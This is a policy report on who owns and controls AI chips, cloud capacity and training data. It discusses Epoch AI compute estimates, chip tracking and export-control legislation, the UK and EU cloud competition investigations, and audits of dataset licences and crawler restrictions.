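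The figure for Google DeepMind involves the most guesswork. Epoch starts with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owns and assumes 69% were installed and running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google's finance chief has said about half of its AI capacity serves Google Cloud. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, which comes to about 1.6 million. Epoch uses the word "vibe-sy" for its own estimate of the split between Meta's AI lab and its advertising business.

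The estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's running chips depends on how long chips take to install. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is three months, and about 12 million if it is six. The five would have used 38% in the first case and about half in the second, although a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. Epoch itself concluded in May that the five probably used less than half, and OpenAI alone 10% to 15%.

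Comparing the two rankings suggests which companies might have the power to coerce others, though neither ranking measures that power. A company that owns far more than it uses has customers it could cut off, and developers that use far more than they own are vulnerable to this. Google owns about three times what its AI developers use, and one of the customers it could cut off, Anthropic, is also a competitor.

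Leasing can also quickly change who uses AI chips, and a list of chip owners would not show the change. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a quarter of the computing capacity Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

### The chips in "Other"

Epoch cannot name the owners of roughly a quarter of Nvidia's chips, measured by computing power, and groups these owners as "Other". It estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the group must hold more than 3 million, which is more than Meta owns. Dozens of smaller AI cloud companies probably own most of these. The rest belong to businesses, research laboratories and what Nvidia calls sovereign AI projects. Those projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

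Sovereign AI is a marketing term for computing capacity meant to serve a country other than the United States. Governments promote these projects, but companies appear to own most of them, and Epoch has no breakdown of which government could give orders to which company. The ownership data also don't show which country the chips are in. This is a serious gap for studying coercion by states, because a state's power over a chip depends partly on whether the chip is on its territory.

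The group also contains most of the chips that smugglers have taken to China. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 that Chinese customers have bought legally from Nvidia since 2022. Epoch's headline figure for China, just over 5% of the world's total or about a million H100-equivalents, excludes smuggled chips. Including them would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%. It would hardly change the 71% held by the five largest owners, provided that, as Epoch assumes, none of the smuggled chips are ones it credits to those owners.

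Resale causes a similar error on a smaller scale. A method based on the chipmaker's revenue assigns each chip to its first buyer, because later sales do not appear in the chipmaker's accounts. This has probably mattered little so far, because most of the world's AI computing power is in chips that are only a year or two old. It will matter more as the large companies replace their chips and sell the old ones.

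### Records that governments can demand

A government can order companies to hand over some of the information that Epoch has to infer. When a US company applies for a licence to export advanced chips, it names the buyer, the intended user and any intermediaries, and gives the quantity and value. These files are confidential under US law. They cover only exports that need a licence, so they omit the chips that American companies buy for data centres at home. A licence also shows only that a company may ship the chips, not that it has done so. According to Epoch, Nvidia had US licences to sell its H200 chips to China but had not begun shipping them by January 2026.

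Industrial-base surveys can collect much more information. The Defense Production Act allows the US Commerce Department to make companies answer questions about their suppliers, customers, stocks and production capacity, and wilful refusal is a crime. The department can question chipmakers and chip buyers separately and compare their answers. If a chipmaker reports selling 50,000 chips to a cloud company that reports receiving 30,000, investigators can question both companies about the other 20,000. The department could also ask how long a buyer would need to switch suppliers, which sales records don't show.

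Forcing a company to answer questions does not help when it does not know the answers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department began a survey of how American companies obtain older types of chip, many of which come from China. That December the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that half of the companies did not know where their chips had been made. Advanced AI chips are easier to trace because they are expensive and few companies make them. But a survey covers only one moment, so its results soon go out of date in a market where the stock of chips tripled in 2025.

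Customs authorities continuously receive declarations that list what crossed a border, its declared value and who imported it. The product codes usually identify a broad class, such as processors or servers, rather than a chip model, and the importer may be a company that assembles servers for someone else. Outsiders mostly see national totals, which can show that a country's server imports have jumped but not who received the servers.

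Reporting duties on data centres would fill part of the gap. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, about 50,000 H100s by Epoch's measure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's 2023 energy-efficiency directive requires annual reports from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for only about 340 H100s. These reports would reveal quite small sites, but they concern energy and water and do not identify who owns or rents the chips.

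### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and approved location, and update the entry whenever someone sold or moved the chip. It would catch the ordinary resales that a revenue-based estimate misses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments could set one up to police a treaty. Inspectors would first establish where every chip is, by checking companies' declarations or by counting chips as they leave the factory. Cameras, repeated inspections or signals from the chips would then show whether the chips had stayed there.

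Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because only a few factories make the chips, while a hidden data centre may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at training one model across many sites, so a search would have to cover small buildings as well as large ones.

Ping-based location verification has attracted the most interest of any method. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, and replies to several servers narrow the area. Network delays make the result imprecise, so the method can confirm a region but seldom a building. Scher and Thiergart point out that the key must stay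 secret, since anyone who extracted it could answer in the chip's place.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared pings with inspections, inventory software and other methods in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). It found that pings backed by physical inspections were the most robust and feasible combination, and that the cost was bearable but not trivial. These checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET thinks their significant shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip should be, even after several sales, and that a trusted third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

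A location check would reveal little about who controls a chip's use. A chip in its approved building passes the check no matter who rents it, and as of early 2026 US export rules allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips in other countries. A registry that recorded the owner, the operator and the largest customers would be more useful for studying coercion. It would also give whoever ran it some of the power that Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, since a government with those records would know which threats would hurt most.

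The most discussed law on location checks is the proposed US Chip Security Act, which was still a bill in early December 2026. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last lawmaker whose consent they needed agreed on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The defence bill's text was released on 8 December with three chip measures, and the House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till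 Kina* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of the three. The other two restrict sales of advanced chips and of chipmaking equipment.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism need not be electronic. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, allows periodic audits at the buyer's site, certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips, or pings. Certificates rely on the owner's word, while pings provide a measurement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, adds that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and unannounced visits are standard in nuclear inspections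 for the same reason. The requirement would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

Sources disagree about whether the industry can comply with the tracking requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

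Congress is also considering a bill to encourage whistleblowers, a cheaper source of information. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward and protect people who report export control violations. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026, and Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists it as awaiting action in the House. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblowers and interviews highly because they can confirm many kinds of claim. An employee may know who actually uses a chip as well as where it is.

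### Checking declared capacity from outside

Chips need electricity and produce heat, and both are hard to hide, so investigators can test a company's claims about its chips without seeing its records. They first need to know how much power each chip uses. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer AI cloud companies, grew from 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of power at the end of 2023 to 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. That is 1,472 watts for each added chip, including the surrounding server and networking equipment. Epoch separately calculated 1,454 watts from server specifications.

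For 2025, CoreWeave published its power capacity but no chip count. Epoch used figures like these to estimate the number of chips, then calculated that CoreWeave should have earned $4.93 billion by renting them out. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. A large error in the chip count would probably have produced a wider gap between the two revenue figures, though Epoch had to assume the rental prices and the share of capacity that customers used (80%).

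Analysts can use satellite images to estimate how much power a data centre can use, or to check the figure a company gives. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so the number and size of its cooling units indicate its power capacity. Images taken months apart show when buildings, substations and cooling equipment appear, and can disprove a claim that a half-built site is fully operational. Building permits and applications for grid connections often state the planned capacity. Electricity companies' consumption records would show whether the chips are running, but the companies seldom publish figures for individual customers.

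Power is a much better guide to the size of a site than to its computing capacity. By Epoch's figures, 100 megawatts of power for computing equipment could run about 69,000 H100s or 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. Each GB200 does the work of 2.5 H100s, so the site with newer chips would have the capacity of 121,000 H100s. Cooling and other overheads add to the uncertainty, because a site may draw 1.1 to 1.7 times the power that its computers use. An analyst who knew only a site's total power could misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of almost three.

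The check also has to use different evidence from the estimate. Epoch based its estimate of xAI's chips on the capacity of xAI's data centres, so checking those data centres again cannot confirm it. Its estimate for Oracle can be checked against separate evidence. Epoch inferred from capital spending and Nvidia's disclosures that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch's separate study of Oracle's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, found about 250,000 installed by September. The two figures are consistent, since Oracle had other sites and customers. If Abilene alone had held more chips than Oracle was estimated to have bought, the purchase estimate would have been wrong.

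Photographs of a data centre do not show who is using it. Epoch estimates that an Amazon data centre in Mississippi holds chips equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, but the belief that Anthropic uses them is based on a claim by at least one industry analyst.

Undeclared sites are even harder to trace. The large data centres that Epoch tracks individually hold only a minority of the world's AI computing power. If an investigator subtracted the chips at known sites from the chips sold, nearly all of the remainder would probably be in ordinary data centres that nobody has mapped, and a secret one would be hard to tell apart from them.

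## How do competition authorities investigate control of cloud capacity?

A cloud company has little power over customers who can leave cheaply, so investigators need to know what leaving would cost. Outsiders can seldom work this out because the evidence is in private contracts, bills and software, but competition authorities can order companies to produce it. Two authorities have recently investigated both Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft, whose cloud service is Azure. The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) studied the British market from October 2023 to July 2025. The European Commission opened its cases in November 2025 and decided them on 8 December 2026.

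### How the CMA gathered evidence

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, studied cloud services for a year and then referred the market to the CMA. The reasons in its *Cloud services market study final report* were mostly about future risks. The market might become more concentrated, and the leading providers might stop competing vigorously if customers found it hard to switch. Ofcom also worried that independent software companies could come to depend on the leading clouds for access to their own customers.

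Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can send a company a notice demanding documents, data or witnesses, and can fine it for failing to comply. In a cloud case, the useful material includes the revenue from each British customer, discount contracts, and internal papers in which managers discuss why customers stay or leave. A research firm that estimates market shares from published accounts does not have this information.

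The companies under investigation can also respond before a decision is final. According to the official timetable in the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, the CMA published its initial theories in October 2023, customer research and working papers in May and June 2024, and a provisional decision in January 2025. It held hearings during this period and received dozens of written responses. AWS and Microsoft could therefore challenge the analysis several times, which is more scrutiny than most outside estimates of control receive. Rivals and customers could respond too, but some of them stood to gain from a finding against the market leaders, so their accounts needed checking against the data.

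Ofcom's *Cloud services market study* (2023), the annexes to the earlier study, covers market shares, profits, switching, technical barriers and discounts. Ofcom removed the confidential figures before publishing it, so outsiders can follow the reasoning but cannot repeat the analysis, and they have to trust the regulator for many of the numbers.

### Market shares and switching

The CMA concluded in the summary of its final decision, *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), that competition in cloud services "is not working well". It defined these services as shared computing resources, such as processing, storage and networking, that customers use on demand without owning the equipment.

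British customers were spending £10.5 billion a year on cloud services, and up to 70% of that went to Microsoft and AWS, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance*. Morningstar's *Amazon, Microsoft harming UK competition in cloud computing* reports that each had a share of up to about 40%, with Google a distant third. These percentages are upper limits because regulators usually publish a company's share as a range to keep its revenue confidential.

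Fewer than 1% of customers switch cloud provider, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's summary of the findings. At 1% a year, about 90% of customers would still be with the same provider after ten years.

When few customers switch clouds, it may be because they cannot afford to leave, or because they like the service and their provider matches any better offer. The CMA therefore needed separate evidence of what makes switching hard for customers who want to leave. Mills & Reeve divide the obstacles into technical and commercial ones. The main technical obstacle is that different clouds' services do not work together, so a developer who has built a product around one company's database service has to rewrite part of it to use another's. TVBEurope's *UK Competition and Markets Authority calls for increased competition in cloud market* adds that staff who know one cloud may lack the skills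 to run another, and that a system split between two clouds may respond more slowly because messages have to travel between data centres.

The commercial obstacles include committed spending agreements, in which a customer gets a discount for promising to spend a certain amount over several years. A customer who leaves early may still owe the rest. Providers also charge exit fees, usually called egress fees, for each gigabyte of data a customer moves out of their cloud.

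Suppose the developer who rents AI chips pays its cloud company $3.6 million a year and stores two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of data there. If it moved to another cloud, an exit fee of five cents a gigabyte would come to $100,000, and rewriting the software might cost $1 million. Running both clouds for three months to avoid interrupting its service would add a second bill of about $900,000. The move would cost about $2 million in total, and the exit fee would make up 5% of it.

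Spread over two years, the move costs $1 million a year, so the cloud company could charge up to $1 million a year more than its rivals before the customer would save money by leaving. The developer in the earlier example of a threatened cut-off also stood to lose $1 million by moving. Switching costs are therefore evidence that a cloud company can coerce customers as well as overcharge them. The two uses require different estimates of those costs, because a customer who plans a move has time to prepare for it.

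Exit fees get a lot of attention, partly because they are easy to see and to ban. The EU's Data Act, which applies to cloud providers of every size, abolishes switching charges in January 2027. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) notes that moving the application is a separate problem from the fees and is still the hard part. In the hypothetical bill, a ban on exit fees would cut the cost of leaving from $2 million to $1.9 million. The fees matter more to a customer that wants to use two clouds at once, because it would pay the fees every time data moved between them.

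### Licences that reach into other companies' clouds

Microsoft also sells software that many organisations run on their servers, and it sets the terms for running that software on other companies' clouds. The CMA found that these terms made AWS and Google less competitive. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, it added that these terms and Microsoft's "large and increasing market share" together further restricted an already limited choice of suppliers.

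Suppose a customer needs $100 of computing and a Microsoft licence that costs $50 on Azure and $80 on a rival cloud. The customer pays $150 on Azure. To match that, the rival has to sell its computing for $70, a cut of 30%, even if its data centres are just as efficient. (These prices are invented, but the mechanism is the one at issue.)

Microsoft's software licence makes the alternatives to Azure worse for the customer without changing the Azure contract, so an investigator who read only that contract would miss the effect. The licence also gives Microsoft some control over computing that it doesn't sell, since a customer who has never used Azure may still have to pay Microsoft to run Microsoft software on AWS. The CMA's findings therefore describe AWS both as a company whose customers are locked in and as a competitor that Microsoft's licences hold back.

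A developer training AI models usually runs free Linux software, so a Windows licence gives Microsoft little power over it. Microsoft has more power over a bank that wants to add AI to systems already built on Microsoft software.

### Profits and prices

If customers are locked in, their suppliers should be able to earn unusually high profits for a long time. Regulators test for this by comparing a company's return on invested capital with its cost of capital, the return that investors require for the risk. In a competitive market, rivals should build more capacity and undercut the leader until most of the gap disappears.

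A cloud company's measured return is sensitive to accounting choices. For example, a company might have $100 billion invested, including $60 billion in servers, and have $30 billion a year left after all costs except the servers' depreciation. If it depreciates the servers over four years, it deducts $15 billion a year, which leaves a profit of $15 billion and a return of 15%. Over six years, it deducts $10 billion a year and the return is 20%. If the cost of capital is 10%, the longer lifetime doubles the apparent excess return from 5 to 10 percentage points. The regulator also has to decide how much of a data centre to count as part of the cloud business when the company also uses it for its own products. Heavy AI investment makes the return look too low, because the company pays for chips before it earns anything from them.

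Even with an accurate profit figure, regulators could not tell whether a high profit came from lock-in, efficiency or an early risk that paid off. They therefore treat profits as supporting evidence, alongside what they have learned about customers switching between providers.

According to *Cloud giants are found to be harming UK competition*, from the campaign group Balanced Economy Project, the CMA estimates that British customers may be overpaying by £500 million a year. That is about 5% of the market. A single customer would probably not notice a 5% overcharge on its bill, because cloud prices and usage change so often.

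### From findings to remedies in Britain

The inquiry group, a panel of independent members that ran the investigation, recommended that the CMA prioritize investigating whether AWS and Microsoft have strategic market status in cloud services. A newer law lets the CMA write rules specific to a company it designates with this status. The group did not itself impose remedies on either company.

The CMA's board did not follow the recommendation. On 31 March 2026 it decided not to pursue the two cloud investigations for the time being and instead opened one into Microsoft's business software, according to *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* by the law firm Macfarlanes. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* reports that it accepted voluntary commitments from the two companies for the cloud market. Macfarlanes expected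 the decision to raise doubts about whether the CMA was using its new powers enough. Voluntary commitments may bring changes sooner than a contested investigation, but a company that breaks one does not face the penalties that come with designation.

The software case has moved faster. On 16 October 2026, the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft, citing strong positions in five areas that include PC operating systems. Salvador reports in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (2026) that more than a million British businesses and public bodies use the products covered. The CMA is also examining cloud licensing, according to The News International's *UK regulator targets Microsoft’s business software over competition concerns* (2026), so this case continues part of the cloud inquiry. The consultation has closed, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13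 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

At an earlier stage, 25 organisations told the CMA they supported designation. One of them, the Open Cloud Coalition, put the cost to the public sector at £60 million a year (Adshead, 2026, *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*). The coalition's members include Google, which competes with Microsoft in both cloud and office software, so its estimate needs the same scrutiny as Microsoft's evidence.

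### Why AWS and Azure missed the EU's thresholds

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. The act covers cloud computing, but the Commission did not designate any cloud service until December 2026.

*AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) sets out the numerical thresholds that are usually used for designation. The company must have had annual turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last one. Its service must also have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

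Amazon and Microsoft are easily big enough, but their cloud users are hard to count because cloud companies mostly sell through contracts with organisations. When a hospital keeps its records on Azure, thousands of patients depend on Azure without having an account there. A chatbot with ten million users might likewise appear in a cloud company's books as one customer. The user threshold works for app stores and social networks, but it misses people who depend on a cloud through someone else's product.

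For such cases, the DMA also lets the Commission weigh evidence about the company's position instead of applying fixed numerical thresholds. The Commission took this route in November 2025, when its *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced three inquiries. Two concerned AWS and Azure. The third, which is still open, concerns whether the DMA's existing rules suit cloud computing. Officials from the Dutch competition authority joined the Commission's team, and the investigators questioned business users, competitors and others.

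The European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft on 25 June 2026 that it expected to designate both. It gave its reasons in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). AWS and Azure are the largest and second-largest clouds in the EU, and their capacity and investment seemed to have far outpaced those of competitors. The Commission also cited their entrenched users, high switching costs, large ecosystems of related services and many years of leading the market.

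It argued separately that the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud, and that AWS and Azure appeared to keep a large part of the extra demand that AI created. If this is right, control over models and control over computing capacity reinforce each other, because a customer who wants a particular model chooses the cloud that offers it and then builds software that is hard to move to another cloud.

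The Commission confirmed its view on 8 December, after the companies had seen the evidence and replied (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Woollacott reports in *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA* (2026) that it again emphasised proprietary technical features that make switching difficult. Both companies have six months to comply, and Kirkwood notes that a gatekeeper that fails to comply can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

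The Commission and the CMA investigated separately and reached similar conclusions about lock-in, which makes those conclusions more credible. But their evidence is not fully independent, because both heard from the same suppliers and probably from many of the same rivals. The Commission's public statements also give few numbers, so outsiders can see what kinds of evidence it used more easily than they can judge how strong each kind was.

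### The companies' objections

Amazon will challenge the designation in court, according to *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026). The company says the decision is wrong on both the facts and the law. Its associate general counsel, Andrew DeVore, argues that designation could discourage investment in infrastructure, delay Europeans' access to AI and raise their costs, according to *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026). These predictions may prove right, though nobody can test them yet. But they concern the effects of regulation, so they would not show that AWS lacks control over its customers.

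If new companies can build large clouds quickly, existing ones should find it hard to exploit customers. Newcomers such as CoreWeave and xAI now rent out AI chips on a large scale, so developers have more sellers to choose from than they did a few years ago.

The CMA's answer is that much of the investment in a cloud is sunk, meaning a company cannot recover it if it leaves the market, and that large providers have lower average costs than small ones. In a passage quoted in IT Pro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*, the CMA conceded to the companies that AI investment can help customers and competition, but said that it "may also deter market entry or expansion by potential rivals". A new company may hesitate to build if it expects the leaders to fill the market with cheaper capacity before it opens.

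Fast growth can also weaken lock-in, because new demand is not yet committed to any provider. Suppose two companies serve 70 units of a market of 100, and demand grows to 130. If they win 12 of the 30 new units, their combined share falls from 70% to 63%, even if no existing customer leaves. If they win 21, their share stays at 70%. The dispute therefore depends largely on who wins the new demand. The Commission says that AWS and Azure appear to keep a large proportion of it, which would be unsurprising if much of the growth comes from existing customers using more. It has not published the proportion, which would do more than any other figure to settle the dispute.

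Microsoft's main complaint is that the Commission left out Google, whose cloud business Microsoft says is growing faster than AWS or Azure. The omission is defensible for general cloud services, because Google has a much smaller share than either and the DMA requires an entrenched and durable position, which fast growth does not establish. The complaint is more convincing for AI capacity, because Google owns more AI computing power than any other company and rents some of it to developers. Google might well rank first among cloud companies in its hold over AI developers.

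The two sides are partly talking about different customers. A large AI developer signs contracts for whole data centres, employs engineers who can adapt its software and may already use several kinds of chip. A hospital or ministry has hundreds of small systems built up over a decade. The authorities' evidence of lock-in is strongest for customers like the hospital, while customers like the developer have benefited most from new providers entering the market. Neither inquiry shows that AWS or Microsoft could dictate terms to a leading AI developer. Smaller developers are in between, since they lack the bargaining power and spare engineers of the large ones.

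### A low index worldwide and a high one in Britain

Worldwide, AWS has about 28% of the cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to Kirkwood. These three shares give an HHI of about 1,421, below the American threshold of 1,800. In Britain, two suppliers with 35% each would alone give an HHI of 2,450, and with 30% each they would give 1,800.

Much of the difference comes from geography. Suppose two regions of equal size cannot easily use each other's clouds. Two companies have 35% each in the first region, and two other companies have 35% each in the second. The leaders contribute 2,450 to the index in each region. In the combined figures, the four leaders have 17.5% each and together contribute 1,225. The index has halved, although no customer has gained an alternative. Real cloud markets overlap more than this, but the worldwide figures do include Chinese providers that sell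 mainly in China and are of little use to a British hospital.

The HHI is less useful to the Commission for the EU. AWS, Microsoft and Google together have around 70% of the European market, according to a Synergy Research Group estimate that Faisal cites. If they split that share in the same proportions as they do worldwide, they would contribute about 1,750 to the index, roughly the American threshold. The finding that AWS and Azure are entrenched therefore rests on switching costs and on how long they have held the top two places, which an HHI calculated for a single year doesn't measure.

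### Harm to competition is a narrower target than coercion

The CMA had to decide whether any feature of the market "prevents, restricts or distorts competition", as *Submission of Dr George R Barker to CMA Working Papers* quotes the statute. The DMA is likewise meant to keep digital markets fair and open to challengers. Both inquiries produced evidence relevant to a power to coerce, especially about the cost of leaving a provider, but an authority could assess competition perfectly and still miss such a power.

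The largest gap in these investigations concerns state control over cloud providers. Competition authorities consider that a customer who can move from AWS to Azure or Google has a real choice, even though one order from the US government could bind all three. European providers had only 15% of the market in 2024, according to Kirkwood's figures, and could hardly have absorbed everyone else's customers at short notice. Making it easier to switch between the American clouds would reduce each company's power over its customers but leave the government's power largely unchanged. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, connected the June findings with Europe's "tech sovereignty", but the criteria for designation do not include a supplier's nationality or the orders its government could give it.

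Evidence about switching also leaves out sudden loss of service, because it describes customers who choose when to leave. In the hypothetical move, the developer spent $2 million and its service never stopped. If the cloud company closed the account without notice, the developer would save the $900,000 for running two clouds at once, but it would earn nothing for the three months that the move took. With earnings of $10 million a year, it would lose $2.5 million on top of the $1 million for rewriting its software, and more if it could not retrieve its data. The worldwide Microsoft outage of 12 to 14 November 2026 showed some of the effects of a sudden loss. Kirkwood reports that it disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing, within a period far too short for anyone to change supplier.

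The remedies, like the evidence, focus on customers who want to leave a provider. Under the new obligations, according to Faisal, a gatekeeper may not impose disproportionate conditions, such as financial penalties, on a customer who wants to end its contract. But a customer facing coercion usually wants to stay, and needs limits on when the provider can suspend its account and a quick way to challenge a suspension.

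Competition inquiries also look for features that affect a whole market, but coercion may need only one target, such as a laboratory tied to a small provider's chips. Market-wide averages would not reveal such a case. The CMA could use its powers to obtain the laboratory's contract, including the suspension clause and notice period, but investigators looking for high prices and weak rivalry have little reason to ask for it.

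## Why is control over data harder to detect?

Thousands of developers can hold copies of the same text, whereas only one customer at a time can use a chip's full capacity. A publisher can sell the same archive to several developers, but it cannot take the copies back later. Withholding data therefore hurts only those who don't already have it or who need up-to-date versions.

The need for fresh data depends on how the data is used. In training, a developer uses a large collection of data to adjust a model's internal numbers, and the finished model runs without the collection. In grounding, an AI system looks up current pages while answering a question and bases the answer on them. A publisher that refuses to let developers train on its data affects only future models, but refusing to allow grounding affects answers from that day on, much as closing a cloud account would.

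### Why a market share of data means little

Data has no common unit. Developers count text in tokens (words or parts of words), speech in hours and pictures in files. Even within one type, the value of data depends on what it is used for. For example, a billion tokens of forum chat will not help a hospital that needs medical notes.

Copying also makes the volume of data a developer holds a poor measure of its control. Suppose three developers each hold the same 10 trillion tokens of public web text, and one of them also has 0.1 trillion tokens of medical records that nobody else can get. By volume, each has about a third of the data, so the HHI is about 3,333, far above the US threshold for high concentration. Yet anyone could download the web text. The medical records are the only data that one developer can keep from the others, and they make up 0.3% of the total.

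A dispute over Google's search records shows the same gap between quantity and value. In July 2026 the EU ordered Google to share search data with competitors (Euronews, *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*, 2026). Rival search engines and AI chatbots will get daily records at prices based on cost. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google tried and failed to have more than 90% of the distinct queries removed from this data. Because popular queries repeat, the remaining data could still have covered a large share of all searches, but it would have lacked the unusual queries, which a small search engine can hardly collect for itself.

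Developers can also replace some data with synthetic data generated by a model. This works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming, and works badly for facts that someone has to observe, such as yesterday's news or patients' reactions to a drug. Synthetic data can shift control to the model's owner, because several leading developers forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models.

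Investigators therefore look for exclusive access, meaning data that one party can use and others can neither obtain nor imitate.

### Tracing where datasets come from

Developers often assemble training data from other people's datasets, which may combine older ones. The original author's restrictions can get lost along the way.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audits 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning, a late stage of training that shapes how a model responds. The datasets come from 44 collections that experts chose because they are widely used. Legal and AI experts, helped by software, recorded each dataset's source, licence and conditions of use. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets and had error rates above 50%. The audit also found that datasets closed to commercial use held much of the scarcer material, such as text in less common languages.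 This finding is closer to evidence of control than a count of restricted datasets, because scarce material is harder to replace.

The same group later audited nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of their content came from sources that restricted commercial use. Anyone who read only a dataset's own licence would usually have missed those restrictions. Dataset builders had also come to rely heavily on platforms such as YouTube, so those platforms' terms of use affect many datasets.

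These audits cover public datasets, so they reveal little about the private collections that leading developers train on. A licence also gives the rights holder a right to sue, which is much weaker control than being able to switch off a server. The licence records may also be wrong, because the person who uploads a dataset usually fills in the licence field and the hosting site may not check it.

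### Which crawlers websites admit

Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages automatically. Many websites have a public file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may and may not fetch their pages. Researchers can collect these files from thousands of sites and compare them with archived versions, so the files are one of the few kinds of evidence about control over data that outsiders can monitor.

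*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined crawling restrictions on 14,000 web domains. Between 2023 and 2024, new restrictions closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The sites' terms of service, which crawlers do not read, restricted crawling for 45% of the collection and often contradicted the robots.txt file.

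No single site owner in this study had much control, since a developer can do without almost any one of them. But their combined restrictions may favour developers that can afford licences or that downloaded the pages earlier. Access to data can therefore become more concentrated even while its ownership remains widely spread.

A robots.txt file is a request, and compliance is still largely voluntary in 2026. A crawler may ignore the file, or a developer may get the same pages from someone else's copy. Some site owners also block crawlers at the server, which the file does not show.

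Robots.txt files are least informative about Google. To appear in Google's search results, a site has to admit Googlebot, Google's main crawler, and Google can then use the same pages for several purposes. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, according to an industry figure cited in the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Site owners can add an entry called Google-Extended to robots.txt to manage the use of their content in training Google's Gemini models, according to Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*. Researchers can count those entries, but they can't see which sites use Google's newer opt-out from AI search, because it is a setting in Search Console, Google's private dashboard for site owners. As more sites use that setting, surveys of robots.txt will increasingly overstate what Google is allowed to do with their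 pages.

### Exclusive licences

A developer may pay for data that its rivals cannot get. Investigators learn about these deals mainly from company announcements, court papers and filings for investors. When the discussion site Reddit prepared to sell shares in early 2024, its prospectus disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. Investigators can tell from that figure that the data had commercial value, but not whether any customer could stop Reddit from selling the same data to others.

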